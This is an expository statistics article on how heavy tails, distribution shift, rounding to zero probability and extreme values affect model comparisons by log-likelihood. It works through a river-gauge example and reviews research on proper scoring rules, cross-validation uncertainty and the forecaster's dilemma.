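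This is not visible in the raw errors. Over the whole set, the RMSE was 9% below the root mean square of the predicted σ. The two figures together imply that at least one of the five points had a predicted σ below about 3% of that root mean square. An error that is moderate in its original unit can still produce a very large NLL if σ is small enough.

In a follow-up, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) fitted Student-t distributions to the residuals of the same 33 sets. The fit was very good for all but two sets, with ν ranging from 1 to 1,743 and often below 6. By his criterion, 16 sets were too skewed for a reliable test based on the mean squared residual. He calls the values of ν only indicative because they depend on the fitting method. A fit to the bulk of a few thousand residuals is also weak evidence about the far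 tail, which determines whether a mean is infinite.

These data show that residuals can be heavy-tailed even after recalibration. None of the data come from experiments on distribution shift, so they don't show how much heavier the tail becomes in a new environment.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed forecasts

The tail of the NLL also depends on the shape of the predictive distribution. If a model outputs a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale σ instead of a Gaussian, its negative log-likelihood is

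NLL = constant + log σ + ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν)

where r is the error divided by σ. The penalty now grows with the logarithm of the error instead of its square. The table gives the cost of an error, in nats, compared with an error of zero:

| Size of the error | Gaussian forecast | Student-t forecast, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10σ | 50 | 7.1 |
| 100σ | 5,000 | 16.2 |

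The standard deviation of this Student-t distribution is √3 times its scale. If the two forecasts have equal standard deviations instead, an error of 100 standard deviations lowers the Student-t forecast's log-likelihood by 18.4 nats.

Two models can make identical point errors and have NLLs with different tails. Suppose the probability that |r| exceeds x falls as x^(−a). Under a Gaussian forecast, the NLL has tail index a/2. Under a Student-t forecast, a large error adds about (ν + 1) log|r| to the NLL. This term exceeds t only if |r| exceeds e^(t/(ν+1)), and the probability of such an error falls as e^(−at/(ν+1)). Because this tail is exponential, the part of the NLL that depends on the error has a finite mean and variance for every positive a. With a = 2, the expected NLL is infinite for the Gaussian forecast and finite for the Student-t forecast.

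Even when this protection is unnecessary, it adds little to the expected NLL. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the Student-t forecast with ν = 3 and scale σ has an expected NLL only 0.07 nats higher than the Gaussian forecast. The choice of likelihood also matters in training. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a study of methods for finding causal links in time series, trained the same network with each likelihood. The Student-t version did better than the Gaussian version on data with heavy-tailed noise, but worse on data with Gaussian noise.

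But a heavy-tailed forecast doesn't necessarily improve the average much. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) compared normalising flows, which are networks that transform a simple starting distribution into a complicated one, on financial data. Starting from a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 instead of a Gaussian changed the test NLL by only 0.4%. Starting from a variance-gamma distribution, whose tails are lighter than a power law, lowered it by 69%. Percentages of an NLL are hard to interpret because its zero depends on the unit of y, but the contrast suggests the fit to ordinary outcomes can matter more than the tail.

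Other scoring rules can be much less sensitive to the same errors. The continuous ranked probability score grows in proportion to a large error, so an error of 100σ gives a Gaussian forecast a score of about 99σ. *SHADE* (2026) tested a forecasting method designed for heavy tails on artificial time series. On the series with the heaviest tails, the median continuous ranked probability score improved by 21.7%, while the maximum NLL fell by more than four orders of magnitude. *SHADE* attributes the gap to a few observations with extremely small predicted densities.

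### Outcomes with a probability of zero

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a discrete outcome exceeds t only if the model gave that outcome a probability below e^(−t). If the model is right and there are K possible outcomes, those with probabilities this low have a total probability below K·e^(−t), so the tail is exponential at worst. Under distribution shift this bound no longer applies, because an outcome the model gives a one-in-a-million probability may occur often.

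If a model assigns zero probability to even one outcome that occurs, its average NLL is infinite, however large the test. The softmax function, the usual final step of a neural classifier, never gives a probability of exactly zero in theory, but rounding can. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models that choose between listed options in a single step, and scored how well they predicted people's choices in psychological experiments. One model, Jev, returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. Its NLL was infinite on five of the nine prediction targets because, on each, at least one person chose an option that Jev had listed at 0.00.

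Rounding to two decimals turns any probability below 0.005 into zero. The original probability would have given a log loss of at least 5.3 nats, but the rounded output doesn't show the exact value. Jev's score was finite on the other four targets, though for two of them the scoring rule replaces zeros with a small positive number.

Keeping more decimals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Another model in the test, Laya, comes with software that rounds to four decimals. On a task in which people judged their own performance, this rounding set the probabilities of 192 of 108,248 responses (0.18%) to zero, which alone made Laya's NLL infinite. Hou estimates that the NLL without rounding would be at least about 2.48, still worse than the 2.04 from giving every option the same probability. If all responses count equally, those 192 responses account for as little as 0.018 nats of that lower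 bound.

The NLL can also be infinite for continuous outcomes. A forecast that confines y to a fixed interval gives zero density to everything outside it, so any outcome there has infinite NLL. Even a Gaussian density, which is positive everywhere, rounds to zero in standard double-precision arithmetic when the error exceeds about 39σ. Software that computes the density first and then takes its logarithm will return an infinite NLL just beyond that point, although the formula gives about 760 nats.

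## How do a few extreme log-likelihoods decide a comparison between models?

Scoring the two river-level models by log-likelihood requires a predicted variance for each. Suppose each model always reports the error variance it had in training, which is 1 for Model A (which ignores the gauge) and 0.2 for Model B (which relies on it). The Gaussian formula then gives these expected negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), in nats per point:

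| | NLL of A | NLL of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 environments without a shift | 1.419 | 0.614 | −0.805 |
| 1 environment with δ = 4 | 1.419 | 26.214 | 24.795 |
| Average over all 20 | 1.419 | 1.894 | 0.475 |

B has the lower average MSE on these environments (0.712 versus 1), but A has the lower average NLL. The shifted environment accounts for 69% of B's total NLL, and without it B would rank first on NLL.

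That percentage depends on the unit of y, and falls to 34% if we measure the river in a unit ten times smaller, but the lead stays the same. B gains 15.3 nats in total over the 19 normal environments and loses 24.8 in the other one.

If a share p of environments has a shift of δ, A's expected lead in log-likelihood is 1.6δ²p − 0.805. The two models tie at p = 0.50/δ² on log-likelihood and at p = 1.25/δ² on MSE. At δ = 4, these thresholds are 3.1% and 7.8%, so if one environment in 20 is shifted, log-likelihood favors A and MSE favors the other model.

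B loses the comparison because of its reported variance. If that variance were 0.712 and its predictions were unchanged, its average NLL would be 1.249, which is better than A's.

### The standard error of a difference

To judge whether a lead could be due to chance, researchers usually take the difference between the two log-likelihoods at each test point,

dᵢ = log p_A(yᵢ) − log p_B(yᵢ)

and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error of their mean. If the mean is approximately normally distributed, it falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. Stan's *loo glossary*, part of the documentation for a widely used package for comparing models, recommends this paired calculation. Some points are hard to predict for every model, and pairing removes that shared variation. Deshpande and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which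 one model wins only if the two models' separate 95% intervals don't overlap.

Now suppose that 5% of all gauges have the fault, so that A's true expected lead is 0.475 nats. An evaluator draws 20 environments at random and collects 50 test points in each. All the points in an environment share the same gauge, so the evaluator treats each environment's average difference as one observation. The typical results are:

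| Faulty gauges among the 20 | Probability | A's measured lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | −0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 6% | 3.04 | 2.10 |

With no faulty gauge in the test, B appears to lead by about 28 standard errors. With one to three, A leads by less than 1.5 standard errors, because the rare environments that put A ahead also make the standard error large. The test therefore makes B's false lead look much more certain than A's true one. The wrong ranking becomes less common only slowly as the test grows, and B still ranks first in about 26% of tests with 100 environments and about 2% of tests with 500.

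With one faulty gauge, treating the 1,000 points as independent would give a standard error of 0.19 instead of 1.28, and that one site would look like strong evidence for A.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which requires the differences to have finite variance. If B's standardised residuals have a heavy enough tail, its NLL has infinite variance, and the difference usually does too. Pairing removes an extreme value only if both models have nearly the same standardised residual at that point.

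Even with a finite variance, skewed differences can make the normal approximation poor. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0, while the mean of n independent differences has the skewness of a single difference divided by √n. For the gauges, the skewness between environments is about 4.1. It falls to 0.92 for the mean of 20 environments and reaches 0.1 only with about 1,700. Bootstrapping has the weakness that Pernot found, since a resample can't include a faulty gauge that is missing from the original sample.

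### Evidence from leave-one-out cross-validation

*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) examines how well this standard error works without a separate test set. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits a model to all the observations except one, computes the log-likelihood of the held-out observation, and repeats this for every observation. The sum of these log-likelihoods estimates how well the model would predict a new dataset of the same size. The log-likelihoods aren't independent, because each observation helps to train the models that predict the others, and no estimator of the sum's variance is unbiased in general.

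The researchers identified three cases in which the standard error is unreliable:

- The models make very similar predictions.
- The models fit badly and the data contain outliers.
- There are few observations, say fewer than 100.

The simulations compared a linear regression on one variable with a regression that added a second variable. Each setting had 2,000 simulated datasets, with between 16 and 1,024 observations, and a further 4,000 datasets were used to find the true difference between the models. The estimated standard error was usually too small when the dataset was small or the extra variable had little effect. In some runs, the mean of one observation was moved by 20 standard deviations. This outlier biased the estimated difference and, depending on the setting, could make it larger or smaller or even reverse its sign. The Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random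 weights, had no practical advantage over the normal approximation.

More data doesn't always remove the skewness. In one case that Sivula and colleagues solved exactly, the larger model adds a single variable with no real effect. As the number of observations grows, the skewness of the estimation error approaches −2^(3/2), or about −2.83. If the variable has any real effect, the skewness approaches zero.

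A short calculation for large samples with known noise variance gives the same limit. Let C measure the strength of the chance correlation between the useless variable and the outcome, scaled so that C is chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The simpler model's true lead, summed over a new dataset, is C/2 nats, while cross-validation estimates it as 1 − C/2. The error is therefore 1 − C, which has a mean of zero and a skewness of −2.83 however large the sample. Cross-validation prefers the larger model when C exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of datasets. The larger model also predicts new data worst in those datasets, because it has fitted the strongest chance correlations.

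The practical effect is small, since one or two nats over a whole dataset hardly matter. This source of skewness also disappears with a separate test set, because the test outcomes aren't used to fit the models. Outliers and small samples remain a problem. Sivula and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, but they expect that when each group of observations gets one joint score, the number of groups will matter more than the number of observations. This agrees with the gauge example.

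Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, apply the method to real data, in a case study they updated in May 2026. Their software reports the difference in total log-likelihood, its standard error, and the probability that the lower-ranked model is really worse if the normal approximation holds:

| Comparison | Difference (nats) | Standard error | Probability |
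|---|---|---|---|
| Milk energy in 17 primate species, two predictors against one | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Reaction times after lost sleep, Gaussian models | 14 | 9.7 | 0.92 |
| The same reaction times, Student-t models | 45 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
| Cockroach counts, flexible count model against Poisson | 4,635 | 686 | 1.00 |

In the sleep data, a few outliers hide a difference between two models. The model that allows lost sleep to slow some people more than others predicts almost every observation better, but with Gaussian forecasts its lead is 1.4 standard errors. The outliers produce very large differences in log-likelihood, which raise the standard error. They also increase the fitted variance, which makes the forecasts too wide for everyone else. With Student-t forecasts, the lead rises to 5.2 standard errors.

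Since version 2.10.0, the software has shown a warning when there are fewer than 100 observations or the total difference is below 4 nats. With fewer than 100 observations, the suggested precaution is to double the standard error, which lowers the probability for the milk data from 1.00 to 0.92. In an extreme example of the second case, which a user posted in the forum thread *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, two models with essentially identical predictions differed by 0.1 nats, but the standard error rounded to 0.0 and the software gave a probability of 1.00 that one was worse.

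Neither of these warnings detects outliers. In the Gaussian sleep comparison, a separate diagnostic flagged a few highly influential observations, for which the software's fast approximation to leave-one-out fitting is unreliable. After Vehtari and Bockting refitted the models without the approximation, the table showed no warnings, although the outliers remained. The gauge test wouldn't trigger either of the new warnings, because it has 1,000 points and a total difference of hundreds of nats.

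### Disagreements that more data does not remove

A small share of the points can also decide a ranking in a very large test. In the straight-line example of Deshpande and colleagues, the true noise followed a Laplace distribution. A model that assumed Gaussian noise had the right line and the lower RMSE, but a model that assumed Laplace noise had the higher log-likelihood, even though its line was displaced. Compared with a Laplace model that has the right line, the Gaussian model lost about 0.073 nats per point and the displaced Laplace model lost about 0.042.

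Much of the Laplace model's advantage comes from large errors. Under the example's distributions, errors above three standard deviations make up 1.4% of the points and favour the Laplace model by 2.6 nats each on average. Without them, the Gaussian model would have had the higher log-likelihood, by about 0.007 nats per point. But about 5,700 of the 395,000 test points had errors this large, so the Laplace model won by describing their frequency correctly rather than by luck.

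RMSE and log-likelihood can also disagree without any extreme values. In the Gaussian-process example, the more accurate model's inflated noise variance spread its density too thinly at almost every test point, which slightly lowered its log-likelihood at each of them.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fitted a line to 100 points with a model that assumed less noise than the data contained. The correct Bayesian calculation for this model put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then replaced this calculation with approximations that deliberately overstated the uncertainty about the line. Test log-likelihood rose, because wider predictions made up for the missing noise. The approximation with the highest log-likelihood put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher who chose it would no longer have concluded that the slope differs from zero.

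The cause is the same in all these examples. Up to a constant that is the same for every model, the expected log-likelihood is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[log(p(y)/q(y))]

where p is the true density, q is the model's density, and the expectation is over outcomes drawn from p. A low KL divergence means that the model gives suitable density to the outcomes that occur. It doesn't guarantee an accurate mean or reliable parameter estimates. Deshpande and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the goal of an analysis before choosing a score.

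### Do extreme values distort the comparison?

B's low log-likelihoods at the faulty gauge reflect a real failure of the model, not a distortion of its comparison with A. B's predictions there are about 3.2 too high, which is seven times its reported standard deviation. B gave almost no probability to the river levels that occurred, and anyone who relied on its stated uncertainty would have been badly misled. On average, B loses as much log-likelihood on one shifted point as it gains over A on 31 unshifted ones, so A should rank first by this score if shifted points are more common than about 1 in 32.

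There is also a theoretical reason to keep the penalty. Deshpande and colleagues note that the log score is essentially the only strictly proper scoring rule that is local, meaning it depends only on the density the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A score that penalises such failures less must therefore either use the density given to outcomes that didn't occur or stop being strictly proper.

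Very large penalties can support a sound conclusion, as the cockroach counts show. The Poisson model scored about 18 nats per apartment worse because the counts varied far more than a Poisson distribution allows. Vehtari and Bockting consider the difference large enough to be certain of the ranking, despite the poor fit.

Extreme log-likelihoods can also leave a ranking correct but uncertain, which is different from distorting it. If 5% of gauges are faulty and a test happens to include one, the test correctly puts A ahead, but A's lead has a large standard error. Testing more environments reduces this uncertainty, whereas deleting the environment with the faulty gauge would give a precise result that favours the wrong model.

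A data error is different. Suppose a test of 1,000 points has no faulty gauge, but a clerk records one river level 21 units too low. Both models miss the recorded value by about 21, which lowers A's log-likelihood by about 220 nats and B's by about 1,100, because B's reported variance is a fifth of A's. The difference of about 880 nats exceeds B's lead of 805 on the whole test, so one typing mistake puts A first. The MSE ranking doesn't change, since the mistake adds about 0.44 to both models' MSEs. Log-likelihood is especially vulnerable to bad records when one model reports smaller variances than the other, even if those variances are correct.

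The size of an extreme value can also be irrelevant to the model's use. Suppose a town issues a flood warning whenever the predicted probability of a flood is above 1%. It would issue no warning whether a model gave a flood a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the flood comes, the town is equally unprepared in both cases, but the negative log-likelihoods are 46 and 461 nats. The extra 415 nats come from the far tail of the predictive distribution, which nobody could have checked against data and which has no effect on the decision, so they would distort a ranking of the models for this use.

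The log-likelihood alone can't distinguish these cases. The diagnostic that flagged the sleep data measures how much the fitted model changes when an observation is left out. Stan's documentation lists misspecification, outliers and data-processing mistakes as common causes of very high values, so an evaluator has to inspect the extreme points. If all 50 points at one site have errors of similar size and the same sign, a faulty gauge is likely, whereas a single large error at an otherwise normal site is more likely to be a recording mistake.

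### The whole distribution of log density ratios

The mean difference combines how often one model does much worse than the other with how much worse it does. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, separate the two for language models. They start from the ratio between the probability of an answer under the data distribution, π(y|x), and its probability under the model, π̂(y|x). The coverage profile is the share of answers for which this ratio is at least N:

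Cov_N = Pr[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N], with x and y drawn from the data

A lower value is better. As N varies, the profile describes the whole distribution of the log ratio, whose mean is the KL divergence. Cross-entropy, the average NLL that developers usually minimise in training, equals the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the model.

N can be read as the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where a language model produces N answers and a checker selects the best. If a good answer is far more than N times rarer under the model than it should be, N attempts will probably miss it. Whether it is a thousand or a billion times too rare then makes little difference to the result, although it changes the cross-entropy.

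Their simplest example is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose "yes" has a true probability of 0.001 and a model is fitted to 500 examples by maximum likelihood. There is a 61% chance that the examples contain no "yes", in which case the model gives "yes" a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N of 2 or more, because the model underestimates only the probability of "yes", which occurs in one case in a thousand.

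Chen and colleagues prove that a low KL divergence limits the coverage profile, since Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e) for N above e, but this limit is often loose. When they trained models on a synthetic graph task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile didn't grow. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile predicted success with best-of-N sampling better than the KL divergence did, and for small N the two were about equally good. This evidence comes from one synthetic task, and most of the paper is theoretical.

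Calculating the profile requires the true distribution, which is normally unknown. For choosing between models, Chen and colleagues therefore compare them with each other. They count the share of test points at which one model gives the outcome at least N times the probability that the other gives it. For each model they take the largest such share against it, and they choose the model for which this is smallest. The same calculation works with densities. For the two river models, with 5% of gauges faulty, the expected shares are:

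| N | Points where A's density is at least N times B's | Points where B's density is at least N times A's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 60% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.2% |

At N = 2 the procedure selects B, which is moderately better at most points. At N = 10 and N = 100 it selects A, because B fails badly at the faulty gauges. The choice of N therefore determines how serious a failure must be to count. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for this simple procedure that is meaningful only for large N, but they also describe a more complex version that works for smaller N.

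Raising the gauge's offset from 4 to 40 would hardly change the shares, but it would multiply B's average loss at the faulty gauges by about a hundred. A single typing mistake among 1,000 points can change a share by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the shares still depend on which environments the test includes. In a test without a faulty gauge, they would favour B at all three values of N.

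## Is the minimum log-likelihood a fair score?

The lowest log-likelihood of any single point in a test favours vague forecasts over correct ones, although it seems like the natural counterpart of the worst-case MSE. Averaging the log-likelihood within each environment and then taking the minimum mostly avoids this problem.

### The minimum over points favours vagueness

Suppose 1,000 outcomes come from N(0, 1). The largest deviation from zero is typically about 3.39. Compare the true distribution with a forecast that has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.39:

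| Forecast | Minimum log-likelihood over the points | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 (true) | −6.67 | −1.42 |
| Standard deviation 3.39 | −2.64 | −2.18 |

The wide forecast is worse on average, but its minimum is four nats better. It has the better minimum whenever the largest deviation exceeds 1.64, which is practically certain with 1,000 outcomes. A flat density between −4 and 4 does even better in the 94% of tests where every outcome falls inside that range, with a minimum of −2.08.

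For a Gaussian forecast centred on zero, if the largest deviation is M,

minimum log-likelihood = −½ log(2πσ²) − M²/(2σ²)

which is highest at σ = M. Because extremes grow with the size of the test, the best σ to report is about 2.7 for 100 points, 4.0 for 10,000 and 5.0 for a million, although the true σ is 1 throughout. In expectation, the minimum over 1,000 points is about −6.9 for the true forecast and −2.7 for the one with σ = 3.39. The pointwise minimum is therefore not a proper score.

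### The forecaster's dilemma

The minimum log-likelihood depends on one case, picked after the outcomes are known. People often do something similar when they evaluate a forecast only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. If forecasts count only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The same dilemma complicated the comparison of weather models on record-breaking heat.

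Lerch and colleagues demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ itself varies with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster always reports N(0, 1), while the extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The "top 5%" columns use only outcomes above 1.64:

| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MSE, top 5% | NLL, all cases | NLL, top 5% |
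|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist does best on the extremes, although it is by far the worst forecaster overall. Exaggeration helps on the selected cases, as it did for the model that predicted 2X instead of X. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, and the mean forecast for them is 0.69 from the perfect forecaster and 3.19 from the extremist. When μ explains most of the variation, the perfect forecaster does best on the extremes too.

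The pointwise minimum would rank the extremist last here, at about −20 in a test of 1,000 points, compared with −6.5 for the perfect forecaster. The extremist does worst on low outcomes, which the top 5% excludes. Scoring only high outcomes therefore favours forecasters who exaggerate, while scoring only the worst point favours those who are vague.

Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected weighted score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). With a weight of 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, that forecast puts all its probability above 1.64. For outcomes from N(0, 1), its density there is 20 times the true one, so its log score beats that of the true density by log 20, or 3.0 nats, on every outcome above 1.64. It gives zero probability to the other 95% of outcomes, but isn't penalized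 for this because their weight is 0.

Grouping cases by the forecast avoids the bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast predicts too much for every item that sold nothing, because expected sales are always above zero. But among items with predicted sales of about five, average sales should be about five. In the simulation above, this check would show the extremist overshooting by 2.5 at every level of the forecast. Grouping by environment also avoids the bias if the evaluator defines the environments without looking at the outcomes.

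### A case study with economic forecasts

Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of US economic growth and inflation, using quarterly data from 1985 to mid-2011. Two of the models predict each variable from its own past, and the other two also use related variables. One model in each pair keeps its coefficients and noise variance constant, while the other lets them change over time.

Over all quarters, the single-variable model with changing coefficients had the best average log score and continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for both growth and inflation, at both forecast horizons. The researchers then kept only quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the data. On these quarters, the model did worse than the version with constant coefficients in all eight comparisons. All four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead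 than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

A tenth of the data is only about 11 quarters, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The simulation is stronger evidence for the dilemma because its true distribution is known.

### Scores that emphasise the tail and remain proper

A proper score can emphasise extremes if it also counts the cases in which no extreme occurred. Lerch and colleagues discuss several such scores, which earlier researchers had proposed. Write f for the forecast density, F(z) for the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and r for the threshold above which outcomes count as extreme. The censored likelihood score is

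−log f(y) if y ≥ r, and −log F(r) if y < r

This score equals the ordinary NLL when the outcome is above the threshold r, and otherwise depends only on F(r), the probability the forecast gave to staying below r. A forecaster who declares an extreme certain has F(r) = 0 and gets an infinite penalty if the outcome falls below r.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, over z from r to infinity

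where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. It adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above r. In the simulation, with r = 1.64, both scores put the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. On the economic data, the threshold-weighted CRPS gave rankings similar to those over all quarters, although the differences were generally less statistically significant.

These scores can mislead if few or no outcomes pass the threshold. Suppose extremes have a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. A test set of 100 points has a 37% chance of containing no extreme. Then the censored score is −log F(r) at every point, and the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better by 0.9 nats in total. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in simulated test sets of 100 points from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, statistical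 tests based on either score increasingly favored the light-tailed forecast over a better, heavier-tailed one.

The weighted scores also don't reliably detect differences better than the ordinary log score. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of their likelihoods over all the data. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log-likelihoods. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only real remedy for the dilemma is to evaluate all the cases, and that weighted scores help show how forecasts do in a region of interest.

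*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows a further drawback of the CRPS: when noise levels differ, its average gives more importance to observations with large uncertainty. The CRPS is proportional to the scale of the outcome, so doubling the correct σ worsens it ten times as much in an environment where σ is ten times as large. The same mistake worsens the log score by 0.32 nats in both environments.

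### What no proper score can show about the tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that expected scores can't identify the forecast with the right tail, no matter how the score is designed. The results cover any property whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values. One example is the highest possible outcome. Another, for heavy-tailed distributions, is the shape parameter ξ used to extrapolate tails, because a mixture's far tail follows the heavier component, however small its share.

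No scoring function can always give the true ξ a strictly better expected score than any other value. Suppose one did, and mix a distribution with a small ξ and one with a large ξ. The expected score under the mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its two parts. As the share of the heavy-tailed part rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected scores for reporting the small ξ and the large ξ therefore changes linearly, from favouring the small value to favouring the large one. The two reports must tie at some share strictly between 0 and 1. But any mixture that includes the heavy-tailed part has the large ξ, so reporting the large ξ should score strictly better there, which is a contradiction.

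Some properties that fail this kind of test can still be assessed indirectly. The variance, for example, can be calculated from the means of y and y², and a score can assess both. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no finite list of such quantities determines ξ, provided that each quantity has a score and that the quantities change continuously as distributions are mixed and can vary over a full range of values.

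Asking for the whole predictive distribution doesn't solve the problem. Let G be the true distribution and F a distribution with a heavier tail. The forecast (1 − λ)G + λF has the tail of F, but under any proper score its expected score is worse than G's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a number that doesn't depend on λ. A small enough λ makes the difference negligible. The proof requires the class of distributions to include all such mixtures and the expected scores to be finite.

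A forecast can mix 99.9% of N(0, 1) with 0.1% of a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has no finite mean. The mixture's density is at least 0.999 times the Gaussian density everywhere, so its NLL is never more than 0.001 nats above that of the Gaussian forecast. If the outcomes are Gaussian, the two forecasts therefore get almost the same average log score.

The reverse mistake is to forecast the Gaussian when the outcomes come from the mixture. The Gaussian forecast then has an infinite expected NLL, so the finite-score condition fails and the log score does separate the two forecasts in expectation. But a test of 1,000 points contains on average only one outcome from the heavy-tailed part, and half of such outcomes lie between −1 and 1.

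Brehmer and Strokorb note that ξ is usually estimated only to help estimate something less extreme, such as a high quantile. Quantiles can be scored directly, and the conditional value at risk can be scored together with the corresponding quantile.

### The minimum over environment averages

Within one environment, the average log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. If a model can give each environment its own forecast, forecasting the true distributions maximises the expected average in every environment, and therefore also the lowest of these averages. Mistakes outside the worst environment don't lower this minimum unless they make another environment the worst, but misreporting can't raise it.

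With finite data, a forecaster can still score slightly better by reporting too wide a distribution. Take 20 environments with 50 outcomes each, all drawn from N(0, 1). Under the true forecast, the lowest average log-likelihood in any environment is about −1.61. Reporting a standard deviation of 1.18 instead of 1 maximizes this minimum, but raises it by only 0.03 nats. With one outcome per environment, the measure would be the same as the pointwise minimum.

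A bigger difference arises when one forecast has to serve every environment. The problem is then a game in which a forecaster chooses a density q and an opponent chooses the least favourable distribution P from a set Γ. The forecaster wants to minimise

max over P in Γ of E[−log q(Y)], with Y drawn from P

Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that, under broad conditions, the solution is the distribution in Γ with the highest entropy. The entropy of P, E[−log p(Y)], is the lowest expected NLL any forecast can have when P is true. The main conditions are that Γ contains all mixtures of its members and that the game has an equilibrium. Adding mixtures of the environments to Γ doesn't change any forecast's worst case, as with worst-case MSE.

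If Γ contains every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the solution is N(0, 1). Its NLL at y is 0.92 + y²/2, so its expected NLL is 1.42 under every member of Γ. The log score is strictly proper, so any other forecast has an expected NLL above 1.42 when the truth is N(0, 1), and therefore a worst case above 1.42.

This criterion favours wide forecasts when the environments differ in noise and the model can't tell them apart. Suppose outcomes are N(0, 1) in quiet environments and N(0, 9) in noisy ones. The optimal forecast under the criterion is N(0, 9), even if only one environment in 20 is noisy. In the quiet environments, this forecast has an expected NLL of 2.07, although 1.42 is attainable. The extra width is a reasonable precaution for someone who needs a guarantee in every environment. The width favoured by this criterion depends on which environments the evaluator includes, whereas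 the width favoured by the pointwise minimum also depends on the number of test points. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject the worst-case criterion.

They also analyse a version that subtracts the entropy of P from the expected NLL, much as excess error subtracts the noise variance from the MSE. This leaves the KL divergence from the forecast to the truth. Among Gaussian forecasts centred on zero, the best variance by this criterion is 3.64, which gives a divergence of 0.28 nats in both kinds of environment. N(0, 9) has zero divergence in the noisy environments and 0.65 nats in the quiet ones. Subtracting the entropy therefore makes the score favour wide forecasts less, but it still favours them.

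### Using the minimum to find failures

The pointwise minimum is useful for finding failures. Model B relies on the river gauge and always reports a variance of 0.2. If its distributions were right, the minimum over 1,000 points would typically be −5.9, and it would fall below −12 in only about one test in 1,000. When one of 20 sites, each with 50 points, has a faulty gauge, the minimum is about −44, and the point that produced it identifies the site to inspect.

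A high minimum is much weaker evidence about a model than a low one. If Model B reported a variance of 10.44 everywhere and kept its predictions unchanged, its minimum would rise from −44 to about −2.9. Model A, which ignores the gauge, typically has a minimum of −6.7 on the same test, so B would score almost four nats higher. But A's expected log-likelihood would be higher than B's at all 20 sites.

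## How should the tail be handled and the results reported?

Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the outlier rate, the share of test points whose likelihood under a model is below a fixed threshold. They compared models that predict how a physical system responds to control signals. Average log-likelihood worked well when the training and test data came from the same distribution, but under distribution shift a few test points had such low likelihoods that they dominated the average.

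### The likelihood floor

They set the floor at 1.47 × 10⁻⁶, "as a salute to five sigma". A standard Gaussian has about this density five standard deviations from its mean, and it corresponds to a loss of 13.43 nats. They reported the outlier rate together with R² and two other measures:

- The likelihood ratio is exp(L − L₀), where L is the model's average log-likelihood and L₀ is that of a Gaussian that ignores the inputs.
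- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is zero when outcomes fall evenly across the quantiles of their predicted distributions, as they should for a calibrated model.

They also simulated each model ten steps ahead and recalculated R² and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic there, because a controller plans over several steps.

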